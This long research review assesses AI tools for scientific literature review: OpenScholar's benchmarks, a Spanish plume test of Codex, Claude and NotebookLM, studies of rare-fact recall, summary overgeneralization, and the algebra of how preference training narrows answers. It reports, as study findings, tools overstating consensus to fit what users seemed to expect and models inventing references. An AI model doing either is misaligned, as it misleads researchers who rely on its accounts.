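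OpenScholar draws on 45 million open-access papers, which the team split into 250-word passages. Given a question, it retrieves the 100 passages whose embeddings match best. It also writes keywords for the academic search engine Semantic Scholar and runs a web search. A separate model reads each passage alongside the question and scores its relevance. The ten best passages, with no more than three from any one paper, go to the model that writes the answer.

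That model writes a draft and up to three comments on it, such as a note that the draft covers only one kind of task. The system revises the draft after each comment, first searching again if the comment points to missing material. Finally, it checks that claims needing citations have them.

This process uses citation counts twice, to rank the results from Semantic Scholar and to add to the relevance scores of passages. Both steps favour well-known papers, which probably suits newcomers more than specialists.

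To test the system, the team built ScholarQABench, a set of 2,967 expert-written questions. For 100 questions in computer science, experts also listed the ingredients of a good answer, about four per question. A language model graded the answers, with 60% of the marks allotted to these ingredients and 40% to general qualities such as length and citations. In the preprint, OpenScholar scored 57.7 out of 100 when it used GPT-4o to write its answers, and GPT-4o without search scored 45.0. This scoring may favor language models somewhat, because the experts could revise their lists after seeing answers from four AI services, and they often asked for background material, which the models readily supply.

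The comparison with people used another 108 questions, for which researchers had written full answers. As Price (2026), in *Journal Article*, reports from the published abstract, graders preferred OpenScholar's answers 51% of the time when a small open model wrote them, and 70% of the time when GPT-4o did. They preferred GPT-4o without search only 32% of the time. The preprint gives more detail:

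| | GPT-4o without search | OpenScholar, small model | OpenScholar, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graders preferred the system's answer | 31.9% | 50.8% | 70.0% |
| Tie | 13.8% | 12.3% | 6.8% |
| Graders preferred the human answer | 54.2% | 36.9% | 23.2% |
| Coverage, relative to the human answer | −0.2 | +0.7 | +0.9 |
| Organization, relative to the human answer | +0.4 | −0.3 | +0.8 |
| Relevance, relative to the human answer | −0.1 | −0.4 | 0.0 |

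The last three rows show differences on a five-point scale. GPT-4o without search is a weak baseline by current standards. In a separate check, 79% of its computer science references and 95% of its biomedicine references did not exist.

Twelve PhD students and postdocs wrote the human answers. All had at least three years of research experience and several publications. The questions were in their own fields, but the instructions called for questions they wanted answered, not ones they could already answer. They could use ordinary search engines but no language models, and took 56 minutes on average. They also had to copy out the supporting paragraph for each citation. "Expert-written" therefore means roughly what a junior researcher can find out and write up in an hour, rather than what someone who has worked on the question for years would write.

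Sixteen researchers, including the twelve writers, graded the answers. The writers did not grade answers to their own questions. Graders spent about five minutes on each comparison. The human answers were about 330 words long, and OpenScholar's answers with GPT-4o were 2.4 times as long, so each pair came to about 1,100 words. Five minutes is about enough time to read that much, but not to open the cited papers as well. Asai and colleagues acknowledge that graders may have paid more attention to writing quality than to factual accuracy.

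Length alone doesn't explain the graders' preference for OpenScholar's answers. For 50 of the questions, the team had GPT-4o shorten those answers to about the length of the human ones. Graders still preferred the shortened answers to the human ones, or called a tie, in 75% of cases, compared with 77% for the full versions. The team reports only the combined figure for the shortened answers, so wins might have fallen while ties rose.

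Coverage seems to matter more to graders than organization or relevance. The answers from OpenScholar's small model were less organized and less relevant than the human ones, but graders still preferred them more often than the human ones. GPT-4o without search wrote answers that were better organized than the human ones but covered slightly less, and graders usually preferred the human ones. When the team read 59 of the graders' explanations, coverage was the most common reason for a preference, though it came up in only 29% of them, followed by relevance (23%), organization (12%) and citations (9%).

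A contrast effect may also have influenced the grades. The reported differences imply that the human answers scored about 4.3 for coverage when compared with answers from GPT-4o without search, but about 3.5 when compared with answers from OpenScholar with GPT-4o. The share of human answers that graders called useful fell from 84% to 58%, although these are supposed to be the same 108 answers. Different graders may account for some of the change, but a decent short answer probably also seems less complete beside one that covers more.

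A person searching by hand for an hour will struggle to cover a topic broadly, so the comparison favours a system that can scan millions of passages. The grading form had no separate score for insight or for placing claims in time, though some graders complained that the system's citations were outdated or less representative than others it could have chosen. The stored papers used for the tests ended in January 2023, and only the live searches could add newer ones.

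Nature Asia's *Computer science* (2026), a press release, describes OpenScholar's answers as "more helpful" than the experts' around 50% to 70% of the time. It also includes the team's warning that such systems cannot fully automate the synthesis of scientific literature. The preferences support only the narrower claim that, in 2024, a system with good search could give a researcher a better quick overview than a colleague with an hour to spend.

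### The Spanish plume: finding the articles

A fuller test needs recent models, a literature small enough to know completely, and graders who know it. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) found such a case in meteorology with the Spanish plume, a layer of warm, dry air that moves north from Spain above moister air and can lead to severe storms in western Europe. Schultz had already led a 2025 review that covered 102 articles containing the exact phrase, of which 18 discuss the plume in substance and 84 mention it in passing. According to the review, meteorologists use the term inconsistently, sometimes for the air itself and sometimes for the wider weather pattern.

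The team tested the tools in July and August 2026, using each company's entry-level paid plan and the highest reasoning settings available. Five tools searched for peer-reviewed articles containing the phrase. Two of them were coding agents, which run on the user's computer and can use its browser.

- Codex, OpenAI's coding agent with GPT-5.6 Sol, found 42 of the 102 articles.
- ChatGPT Deep Research, also with GPT-5.6 Sol, found 40.
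- Gemini Deep Research, with Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 16. It reported 35 but named only these.
- Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent with Claude Opus 5, found 15.
- Claude's web interface, also with Claude Opus 5, found 7.

Together the tools found 57 articles. Passing mentions are hard to find and often not worth finding, but each tool also missed important articles, finding only 4 to 12 of the 18 substantial ones.

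The team then ran the two coding agents twice more with the same prompt, first without access to a university library and then with it. Codex's article count rose from 42 to 82, and Claude Code's from 15 to 79. This is the largest effect of access shown by any result so far.

Paywalls weren't the only obstacle, because some websites also blocked automated requests. The American Meteorological Society makes its articles free after a year, but its website blocked Claude Code. Before the login, Claude Code found none of the society's 11 articles, while Codex, which the site didn't block, found 8. The login also got the agents past some of these blocks, so the test can't show how much of the gain came from subscriptions alone.

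Some papers are hard to find because databases don't make their full text searchable. A search for "Spanish plume" returned 11 results in Web of Science, which searches titles, abstracts and keywords, and 183 in Google Scholar, which searches full texts. Wiley provides older articles from the journal *Weather* only as scanned images, and the five tools together found just 2 of the 11 from before 2005.

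An agent could confirm a match in this search by finding the exact phrase. The searches by topic in earlier tests, such as the one based on survey articles, also require deciding which papers belong, and a library login would not help with that.

### Judging what each article contributes

Next, the team gave PDFs of all 102 articles to Codex, Claude Code and NotebookLM, which by then ran on Gemini 3.5. Each tool had to fill in a table with 17 columns for every article, including one for the role the plume plays in it.

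All three tools classed the 18 substantial articles correctly, but they also classed many of the 84 passing mentions as substantial: Codex 66, NotebookLM 65 and Claude 34. Their success with the 18 is less impressive because a tool that classed all 102 articles as substantial would also have got them right. After allowing for chance, the agreement of Codex and NotebookLM with the published review was close to zero, and Claude's was only fair.

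The tools were much better at copying text. Every quotation in Codex's and Claude's tables appeared word for word in the article. NotebookLM altered the wording of 7 of its 101 quotations and gave the wrong page number for over half of the rest.

On other judgments, the tools differed in how readily they answered yes. The published review had recorded a trough of low pressure ahead of a cold front in seven articles. NotebookLM identified six of them but also reported the trough in 33 articles where the review had not. Codex found only one of the seven but reported no others. The team counted every departure from the review as an error, so some of the disagreements may be mistakes or debatable calls by the reviewers.

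For a researcher, mistaking a mention of a subject for a discussion of it matters more than an occasional misquotation, because it makes the literature look larger and better established than it is. Ordinary citation checks wouldn't reveal the problem, since the articles exist and contain the phrase.

### Accurate syntheses, and a dispute about insight

The same three tools then wrote syntheses organized around ten themes, such as how the term had evolved, where the air comes from, and where researchers agree or disagree. Two specialists, Schultz (reviewer A) and Anderson-Frey (reviewer B), rated each theme from 1 to 5 on five criteria without knowing which tool had written which synthesis. Anderson-Frey is an expert on severe storms who had not worked on the earlier review. The table shows the scores for three of the criteria and the average of all five.

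| Reviewer and tool | Veracity | Insight | Usefulness | Average of all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, NotebookLM | 4.2 | 3.4 | 3.3 | 3.68 |
| A, Codex | 3.7 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.34 |
| A, Claude | 4.3 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 4.32 |
| B, NotebookLM | 3.7 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.78 |
| B, Codex | 3.8 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.92 |
| B, Claude | 3.6 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 2.82 |

Both reviewers rated every tool higher for veracity than for insight, which fits the complaint that the answers are correct but shallow. Reviewer B described one of Codex's answers as "plausible-sounding discussion that kind of circles around a whole lot of nothing".

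But the size of the gap depends a lot on the reviewer. For Claude, it was 1.1 points according to reviewer B and only 0.1 according to reviewer A, who gave Claude's insight a respectable 4.2. Reviewer A ranked Codex last, and reviewer B ranked it first. They gave the same rating only 24% of the time, compared with about 20% if both had chosen scores at random. Al Kalbani and colleagues conclude that the syntheses offered little insight, which fairly summarizes reviewer B's ratings but not reviewer A's ratings of Claude.

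The prompt may also have held the tools back. It required a source and page number for every claim, banned outside knowledge, and required each statement to be labeled as a finding, an author's interpretation or an inference across articles, without defining the last. The team points out that these rules penalized unsupported statements but didn't reward well-founded interpretations. The team tried only one prompt and ran each tool once, so nobody knows how much better the tools would have done if asked for an argument.

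Claude cited all 18 of the substantial articles, but it cited 79 of the 102 articles overall. Codex cited only 27, of which 13 were substantial. Its choices leaned towards older work. Of the articles that use the plume as an integral part of their argument, it cited seven of the eight from before 2020 but only two of the six from 2020 onwards.

Only a specialist would have caught some of the errors. One synthesis described the plume as a warm, moist layer. Several of the articles do the same, but the original 1968 definition has warm, dry air above a moist layer. NotebookLM also attributed a sentence from a referee's comment on the manuscript to the article itself.

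The clearest fault shared by all three tools was overstating consensus when asked for areas of agreement, although the prompt had told them not to claim a consensus that the sources didn't demonstrate. NotebookLM wrote of "absolute consensus". In the cuprate study, an earlier version of NotebookLM made a settled question look open after the team had told it to present different perspectives. In both cases the answer matched what the user seemed to expect. A researcher who wants to know whether a field agrees should probably avoid asking for either agreement or disagreement, and should check the dates and the evidence behind each claim.

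### Proposing what to study next

The last theme was research gaps. NotebookLM listed four, all presented as gaps the articles had already identified. Codex and Claude also inferred some themselves, and several resembled the recommendations in the published review. They proposed a clear definition of the plume, calculations of the air's path over many events, and studies of how storms begin.

This was one of the better results, but the prompt gave the tools some help. Four of the ten themes reflected concerns that the review had raised, such as how researchers use the term and what evidence they have for the air's origin. After writing about those problems at length, a tool could easily list them as gaps. The prompt had less influence on Codex's proposal to study plumes that produce no storms, which the review also recommends. But the review had been public for over a year, so the models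 may have seen it in training.

Reviewer A objected mainly that all three tools proposed research on subjects broader than the plume, such as modelling small-scale cloud processes. He rated Claude's answer highest, partly because it stayed closest to the topic and separated the gaps other researchers had stated from its own. Reviewer B rated the three about equally.

### Why the verdicts differ

The age of the models doesn't explain the disagreement. GPT-4o was one of the systems that disappointed the cuprate panel, but it also generated the answers in the version of OpenScholar that beat human answers 70% of the time. In 2026, reviewer B still gave much newer models low marks for insight.

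The standard of comparison explains more of the difference between these verdicts. OpenScholar was compared with an hour's work by a junior researcher. The cuprate panel compared answers with what leading physicists thought a full answer should contain, and reviewer A had spent far longer on the plume literature than any of the researchers compared with OpenScholar had spent on their questions. An answer could easily be better than the junior researcher's and still disappoint the cuprate panel or reviewer A.

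The scores also depend on the criteria. OpenScholar's graders scored coverage, organization and relevance, and a system that searches widely has an advantage on coverage. The cuprate panel also scored coverage, but against everything the experts knew. This is a harder test, since a reader who doesn't know about the ultrasound experiments won't notice if they are missing. Only the plume study scored insight separately, and its two reviewers disagreed on how much there was.

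Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DEER*, set newer research agents 50 report-writing tasks in 13 fields, with guidance from specialists on what each report should cover. They found that current systems produce well-structured reports with citations but often fall short of what an expert would ask for, which lends some support to the less favourable verdicts. Language models graded the reports, though, so the results can't replace a specialist's opinion.

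The cuprate and plume tests included no human syntheses, so it is hard to know how much of the shallowness comes from the models and how much from the difficulty of satisfying an expert. In a better comparison, experienced specialists would write syntheses with the same sources and instructions as the models, and other specialists would grade all of them blind, for insight as well as coverage.

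## Experiments on sources, workflow and summarising

Grading a model's answers doesn't show why they are shallow. To find a cause, an experimenter has to change one thing, such as the papers the model receives or the wording of the request, and keep everything else the same. Few experiments on literature reviews do this cleanly. Studies of how models learn facts are better controlled, and they test the simplest explanation, that a model can't mention details it never learned.

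### Rare facts

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) tested whether models of the time answered trivia questions more accurately when more of their training documents mentioned both the subject and the answer. For a question about where Dante was born, these are the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), got about 25% of the questions right when there were around ten such documents, and over 55% when there were 10,000.

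To check whether questions about rare facts are simply harder, the team trained a smaller model twice on the same web text, the second time without any of the documents they had matched to a sample of the questions. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions that had lost many documents, while both versions did badly on questions that had few to lose. So repetition in the training text does seem to cause the difference in accuracy. The team estimated that BLOOM would need over a quintillion parameters, millions of times more than it had, to answer questions about rare facts as well as people who could see the relevant Wikipedia text.

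For facts on Wikipedia, newer and far smaller models have closed much of this gap. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 such facts, measuring storage and recall separately. To test storage, they gave a model the Wikipedia passage up to the point where the fact appears and checked whether it could supply the fact. To test recall, they asked questions without the passage and in both directions, such as where Oasis played their first gig and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts. The two models failed to recall 26–34% when they had to answer at once, and 11–12% when they could reason first.

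Failures on rare facts came mainly from recall rather than storage. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited fifth of the pages and 99.5% from the most-visited fifth. But it could recall only 63% of the rare facts it had stored, compared with 85% of the popular ones. Reasoning before answering added 20 percentage points for the rare facts and 11 for the popular ones.

These results suggest that a general answer may leave out facts the model could have supplied if asked more specifically. A specialist who names the technique or the material gives the model some of the context that helped it in the storage test. The results don't show that a model has stored a measurement that appears in only one paper from 1994, because even an obscure Wikipedia page is much better known than most research papers.

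A subject's popularity can also affect coverage and accuracy differently. *Beyond Questions* (2026) covers 600 subjects from the database Wikidata. GPT-5.4's recall was 47% for the most popular subjects and 34% for the least popular, but its precision was lower for the most popular (62% against 69%). DeepSeek V3.2's recall and precision both rose with popularity.

Search helps language models most on subjects they remember poorly. When Kandpal and colleagues gave models the right Wikipedia paragraph, the models no longer did worse on rare questions. A simple keyword search that supplied three paragraphs also helped most on rare questions. *Think Before You Link* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a newer model with 8 billion parameters, which had to work out which Wikipedia entry a name referred to. Adding search improved its results by 3.8% overall, but by 18.8% for subjects with sparse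 entries.

Failed searches caused 72% of the remaining errors in that experiment. As *With Argus Eyes* (2026) explains, search by embeddings is weaker on rare subjects, and in earlier tests it did far worse than keyword search on simple questions about named things. Retrieval therefore moves part of the problem from the model's memory to the search engine. A researcher interested in a rare compound or instrument should probably search for its exact name as well as describe the topic.

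### Famous papers

The same effect appears when models name papers from memory. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and scored each reference for accuracy and relevance. All but one of the models tended to score higher on topics with more published work. The best model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 0.90 out of 1 on climate change, which has about 1.2 million papers, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32. This comparison is a little unfair, because naming ten relevant papers is harder for anyone when only 32 exist.

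Smith and colleagues also looked up how often other papers had cited the references that the models got right. The median was 2,419 citations for the smallest Llama 3.1 model (8 billion parameters) and 806 for the largest (405 billion). Larger models therefore recall more of the less famous work, but a paper with 806 citations is still famous in most fields. The true medians may be somewhat lower, because the team could not find citation counts for about a tenth of the references, and these were mostly obscure.

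Researchers favour famous papers too, and someone asked to name ten papers on climate change from memory would probably list classics. Smith and colleagues did not compare models with people, so their results can't show whether models are more biased. The physics projects come closer to that comparison, because ChatGPT Deep Research found a much larger share of the experts' highly cited papers than of their recent ones. But recent papers have had little time to collect citations, and the model may also have seen fewer of them in training, so this result can't separate the effect of fame from that of age.

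### Summaries that drop the limits

A model can also omit important details from its summary even when it is given the right paper. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts, which were 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals and 100 full medical articles. The team tested the six newest models in March 2025.

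The researchers counted a conclusion as broad if it applied a result to a whole category of people or things without saying how many, put a past-tense result into the present tense, or turned a finding into a recommendation. One trial found that the drug dulaglutide, at two specific doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 called the drug an effective and safe treatment option for such patients, but left out the doses, the duration and the comparison with a placebo.

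Twenty of the 100 medical abstracts had a broad conclusion. The table shows the share of summaries that had one, first with a plain request and then with an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

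Asking for accuracy made broad conclusions more likely for every model in the table except Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and nearly doubled the odds of one across the experiment. The cause is unknown. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may make it more likely, as telling people not to think of something can bring it to mind, but they did not test this. Asking models to work step by step made no significant difference overall.

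Claude's summaries were the closest to the originals. Peters and Chin-Yee found no significant difference between the two, but that doesn't rule out a difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote broad conclusions for 40% of the medical abstracts, twice the share in the originals, and this difference narrowly missed significance.

Experts had already summarized the full articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors, which allowed a comparison with the models. The experts' conclusions were not significantly broader than the articles' own. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the experts' summaries. But the experts knew they were writing for doctors, and the models had no stated audience, so some of the difference may come from the instructions.

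The measure is also strict about tense. In the detailed results for the four oldest models, the number of summaries that broadened a conclusion always equals the number that changed from past to present tense. Many readers would not object if "was associated with" became "is associated with". Some of those summaries will also have lost a quantity or a condition, as the dulaglutide summary did, but the headline figures don't show how many lost something that matters to a specialist.

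Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, had a language model rate the strength of the main claim in different parts of the same papers. Outside the social sciences and humanities, claims tended to be stronger in the abstract than in the discussion. Even a faithful summary of the abstract could therefore be more confident than the full paper. This is a further disadvantage for tools without library access, which already can't open some papers.

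The models in those summarising tests are now old. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) found a related fault in much newer ones, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The test used 40 research questions from papers that a 2026 conference had accepted as new and that appeared after the models were trained. Six models searched for earlier work on each question, without access to the paper that answers it, and told the user whether anyone had studied the question.

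One question was whether a model could predict which personal information someone would share from a few of their past decisions. GPT-6 Sol answered "Yes—substantially" and cited a paper that had used much more history in other settings. Across the 40 questions, the models described 43 cited papers as answering or nearly answering the question, and a separate check found 34 of those descriptions wrong. In most of these cases, the paper was on the right subject but differed in several important respects, such as the setting, method or outcome, and specialists ask about earlier work to learn about those differences.

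GPT-6 Astra stated plainly that a question was open in only 8% of its ordinary answers, but judged 98% of the questions open when it had to answer yes or no. Part of that gap comes from the format, since a yes-or-no answer can't express doubt. In a second test, where every model received the same papers, Astra put the average chance that an earlier study existed at 25%, so some hedging was reasonable. The wrong descriptions of cited papers are better evidence of a real fault. However, language models did all the grading, including the check on the cited papers.

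### One field, several reviews

In *Writing literature reviews with AI*, Lahlou, Gouttebroze and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of papers matters when the model and prompt stay the same. They used a subject they know well, how food systems become more sustainable. From a collection of 280 papers, Claude chose the 31 it rated most relevant, and two of the researchers chose their own 31. Only six papers were on both lists, compared with the three or four expected by chance. Claude then wrote a review of about 1,500 words from each list.

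The review based on Claude's list was mainstream and politically neutral, and followed the field's standard theory. The one based on the researchers' list was critical, dwelt on power and colonial history, and never explained the standard theory. The prompt had not asked for either slant. With only one review from each list, some of the difference may be due to chance, but the two reviews would give readers quite different ideas of the field.

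The team takes the small overlap as indirect evidence that Claude prefers mainstream papers, but the lists may have differed for other reasons. The team did not compare the papers' citation counts, and the two researchers themselves agreed only modestly when they first rated the collection. Their agreement was 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, while Claude's agreement with one of them was 0.17.

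Both reviews were generic. They had no direct quotations or page references and few statistics, and they did not separate strong studies from weak ones. Some sentences gave a paper's topic instead of its findings. One, for example, stated that a paper identified how learning networks help sustainable farming spread, but not what it found. Claude also left 11 of the 31 papers out of the second review, and one researcher spent eight hours finding and filling the gaps.

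The length limit probably explains some of this, because 1,500 words for 31 papers is about 48 words each. But adding a number does not guarantee depth. The second review correctly stated that conservation work brought in less than 10% of income for 81% of participating Dutch farms. Claude used the figure to question whether market-based approaches can survive, but left out the discussion in which the original paper had used it, about how essential subsidies had been.

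The researchers then edited the second review. They restored the missing papers, explained the standard theory, connected the studies to each other, and added a rival theory that fits their own field data better. Lahlou already knew of this theory but had not mentioned it, to test whether the search would find it. The search missed it. The edited version was about 3,300 words long, more than twice the original, so its greater depth came from extra space as well as expertise. The team judged its own edits without blind graders, so its preference for the edited version is weak evidence, though anyone can count the papers missing from the original.

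### More text in the prompt

If Claude omitted papers because it had too much to read, a model with a larger context window, the amount of text it can use at one time, might do better. *LLMs for Academic Workflows* (Chaudhry, Hao and Alwahaby, 2026) compared reviews written with long and short contexts on ten questions about AI in education. The paper was posted in August 2026, but its model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, was already in use when the cuprate panel ran its test in 2024. Both versions used the same prompt and drew on up to 150 papers per question. The short-context version also had three rounds of writing, to make it as long as the other.

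The long-context reviews averaged 56.9 out of 75 points and the short-context ones 55.4. The long-context reviews scored higher on five questions, lower on four and the same on one. They cited more relevant work but were also more repetitive. The number of writing rounds differed too, so even these small differences may not come from the context window.

All 20 reviews earned at least a "good" rating, although the graders found many of them descriptive, with little analysis or connection between sources. This was possible because only two of the 15 criteria, each worth up to five points, are for these skills, one for synthesis and one for critical analysis. Others cover grammar, spelling, conjunctions and reference format. A review with the lowest mark for both synthesis and analysis could still score 67, well above the 60 needed for "excellent".

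The faults the graders describe are more informative than the scores. One review, on ethics and bias in educational AI, included a sentence about a paper on training AI systems to play the video game StarCraft. It also failed to cite two researchers whom the graders considered essential. The papers came only from Semantic Scholar and arXiv, so the search may have missed those researchers' work before the model wrote anything. (Chaudhry is affiliated with ResearchPal, which makes an AI tool for literature reviews.)

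### What a researcher can change

The evidence is strongest for the choice of sources. In the Spanish plume test by Al Kalbani and colleagues, both agents found much more with a library login. Even one paper can change how much an answer hedges. Zyskind gave six models four papers on each of a set of open questions, then replaced only the most closely related paper with a less related one. The share of hedged answers fell from 61% to 33%. The effect was much smaller when a model had retained the missing paper from training, so a researcher can't fully control an answer by choosing what to upload.

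None of these experiments tested the effect of telling the model who the audience is, separately from other instructions. The cuprate team named an audience for NotebookLM, but only as part of a longer set of instructions. Naming the audience takes one sentence and may well help.

More evidence supports asking specific questions. When Zyskind had the models check each cited paper separately, usually with its full text, they rejected 31 of the 34 wrong descriptions. They also kept most correct descriptions, 230 of 245, in a larger test on questions made by changing one part of a published study. Lahlou and colleagues got much better summaries when they asked for particular information from particular parts of a paper, such as the methods, though they give no figures.

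Changing the order of the answer had a smaller effect. Telling the models to begin with their verdict raised the share of answers that clearly called an open question open only from 52% to 63%, because the account of earlier work that followed often made the verdict unclear again. Zyskind then built answers from a template that put the yes-or-no judgment first and used the separate checks to describe what the closest paper had left undone. This raised the share to 92%. Some gain was almost guaranteed because the template copies the judgment, but the result shows that the models could supply the parts of a clear answer when asked for them one at a time.

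Follow-up prompts can help or do harm. Some members of the cuprate panel found them useful, and Claude gave Lahlou and colleagues a sharp critique of its own review when they asked it to compare that review with their edited version. But when they asked it to act on the critique, the text grew to 8,847 words against a target of 3,760 and became steadily more radical. One draft suggested that real change might require land occupations and food riots. Later drafts added themes, such as gender, that the papers hardly covered, and the researchers had to ask for a more moderate version.

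Starting a new conversation avoids some of that drift. Zyskind used a new session for every reply so that a model's earlier answer could not influence its later judgment. A researcher can do the same by opening a new chat, uploading one important paper and asking which parts of the research question the paper leaves unanswered.

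## Why preference training can narrow a model's answers

Preference training can make a model's answers much more alike, even when the people comparing them have only mild preferences. This follows from the quantity that the training maximizes, and the derivation needs only school algebra. The idea that this narrowing leads to shallow literature reviews depends on further steps, which have less support.

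### What the training maximizes

RLHF adjusts the assistant to make the following quantity as large as possible, where the reward is the reward model's score:

average reward − β × divergence from the starting model

The starting model is the copy saved just before RLHF, usually after fine-tuning on examples. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the assistant has moved from it. Each answer's current probability is divided by its starting probability, and the divergence is the average natural logarithm (ln) of this ratio over the answers the assistant now gives. If nothing has changed, every ratio is 1, every logarithm is 0, and there is no penalty.

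The number β (beta) sets the size of the penalty. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, say it is usually set between 0.01 and 0.1.

The best possible solution has an exact form. To get an answer's final probability, multiply its starting probability by exp(reward/β), then divide by the sum of these products over all answers so that the probabilities add up to 1. Here exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The sum cancels when we compare two answers, A and B:

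final odds of A against B = starting odds × exp((reward of A − reward of B)/β)

This formula follows from the effect of moving a little probability from B to A. The move raises the average reward in proportion to the reward gap, and it raises the penalty in proportion to β times the logarithm of the ratio of current odds to starting odds. Moving more probability adds more reward than penalty until the two increases are equal. They are equal when ln(final odds/starting odds) = reward gap/β, which is a rearrangement of the same formula.

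### How a small majority becomes a near-certainty

Developers usually turn people's choices into rewards with the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the odds of a rater choosing answer A over answer B are exp(A's reward − B's reward). If 60% of raters prefer A, the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, so A's reward is higher than B's by ln 1.5, about 0.405.

Suppose the starting model gives A and B equally often, and β is 0.1. Dividing the gap by 0.1 makes it ten times as large, so the final odds are 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58 to 1. The trained model gives answer A 98% of the time, although four raters in ten preferred B.

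The table below shows why such a lopsided result scores best on this measure. Only the gap between the rewards matters, so B's reward is set at 0.

| Share of answers that are A | Average reward | Penalty | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.203 | 0.000 | 0.203 |
| 60% | 0.243 | 0.002 | 0.241 |
| 90% | 0.365 | 0.037 | 0.328 |
| 98.3% | 0.399 | 0.061 | 0.338 |
| 100% | 0.405 | 0.069 | 0.336 |

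A model that matched the raters' 60/40 split would score far below one that almost always gave A. Even dropping B completely would incur a penalty of only 0.069, so the penalty does little except keep the model just short of giving A every time.

Slocum and colleagues prove the general rule for two answers. Each answer's final probability is proportional to its starting probability times s^(1/β), where s is the share of raters who prefer it. If both answers start out equally likely, 80% of raters prefer A, and β is 0.1, A appears 99.9999% of the time. At β = 0.01, even a 60/40 split gives odds of about 4 × 10¹⁷ to 1 in favor of the preferred answer.

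At that setting, a reward gap of 0.1 makes A about 22,000 times as likely as B. That gap corresponds to a 52.5% preference for A, which could easily be an error in the reward model. Chance errors could therefore decide which of two equally good answers the trained model gives.

The result also depends on the starting odds. If the starting model gave B four times as often as A, training on the 60% majority would still leave A favoured by 14 to 1. The two answers would end up equally likely only if B had started out 58 times as likely as A.

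All of this describes the best solution, and real training may stop well before reaching it. Training pushes a model towards the 98%, but the figure does not predict how a particular assistant will behave. Researchers have nonetheless measured substantial losses of diversity in practice. An "answer" here means a complete text, so a model could settle on one wording without losing any content, or keep varying its wording while making the same point.

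Researchers call it mode collapse when a model concentrates its answers on one or a few of the many valid ones. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes a proof that the divergence penalty prevents this, because the best solution gives some probability to every answer that had any at the start. The proof is correct, but it shows only that these probabilities stay above zero. In the 80/20 example, B keeps a probability of about one in a million, so a user will almost never see it.

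### What this does to output recall

Suppose a question has ten valid answers and a model gives one per attempt. If all ten are equally likely, the chance of missing a particular answer in ten attempts is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. On average, ten attempts produce about 6.5 different answers, an output recall of 65%.

Now suppose that one answer has a probability of 0.91 and the other nine have 0.01 each. In ten attempts, the common answer is almost certain to appear, but each of the others has less than a 10% chance of appearing. The average number of different answers falls to about 1.9. A user would need about a hundred attempts to see as many different answers as a model that gives all ten equal probability produces in ten.

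With β at 0.1, preference training can turn the first model into the second even if raters prefer the leading answer to each of the others only 61% of the time. Every answer is still valid, so checking the model's accuracy would not reveal a problem.

### Giving variety its own weight

Slocum and colleagues trace the problem to the two parts of the divergence. One favours spreading probability over many answers, and the other favours answers to which the starting model gave high probability. Because β multiplies both, a developer who raises it to get more variety also ties the assistant more closely to its starting version.

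Their remedy, Soft Preference Learning, gives the spread its own weight, α (alpha). An answer's final probability is then proportional to

(starting probability)^(β/α) × (share of raters who prefer it)^(1/α)

If α equals β, this is ordinary preference training. With β still at 0.1, raising α to 0.2 cuts the odds of A in the 60/40 example from 58:1 to about 7.6:1, so A appears 88% of the time. At α = 1, A appears 60% of the time, matching the raters' preferences.

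The drawback is that the starting model's probabilities also have less influence. At α = 1, a text that was a thousand times less likely than another under the starting model becomes only half as likely, all else being equal. Much of the text that the starting model gives a low probability is badly written, which may be one reason why quality fell at high settings in the team's tests.

Another reason, the team suggests, is that some exaggeration of the majority preference may be useful because it filters out raters' mistakes. Raters disagreed with each other 37% of the time in the team's main preference dataset, and much of that disagreement may be random error.

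They tested the method on versions of Mistral 7B, a small open model, using a variant of direct preference optimization. At a given level of quality, the method produced more varied answers than raising the temperature did. In mathematics, standard preference training did best on easy and medium problems, but on the hardest grade-school problems, with 128 attempts at each, the new method beat it by 10%.

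So a narrow model may be the better choice for someone who will read only one answer, as a researcher who asks for a summary usually will. Someone who wants twenty different explanations for an odd measurement would do better with a model that hasn't put nearly all its probability on one explanation.

### A preference for familiar text

Slocum and colleagues take the raters' preferences as given. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose a reason why raters would favour one of two equally good answers. Psychologists have long found that people like text that is familiar and easy to process, and tend to judge it more truthful. If raters do this, the reward contains a bonus for typical text:

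reward = true quality + w × ln(probability under the base model)

The base model's probability serves as a measure of how typical a text is, and w is the strength of the bias. If the base model is also the starting model, as the team assumes, substituting this reward into the formula for the best solution gives a final probability proportional to

(starting probability)^(1 + w/β) × exp(true quality/β)

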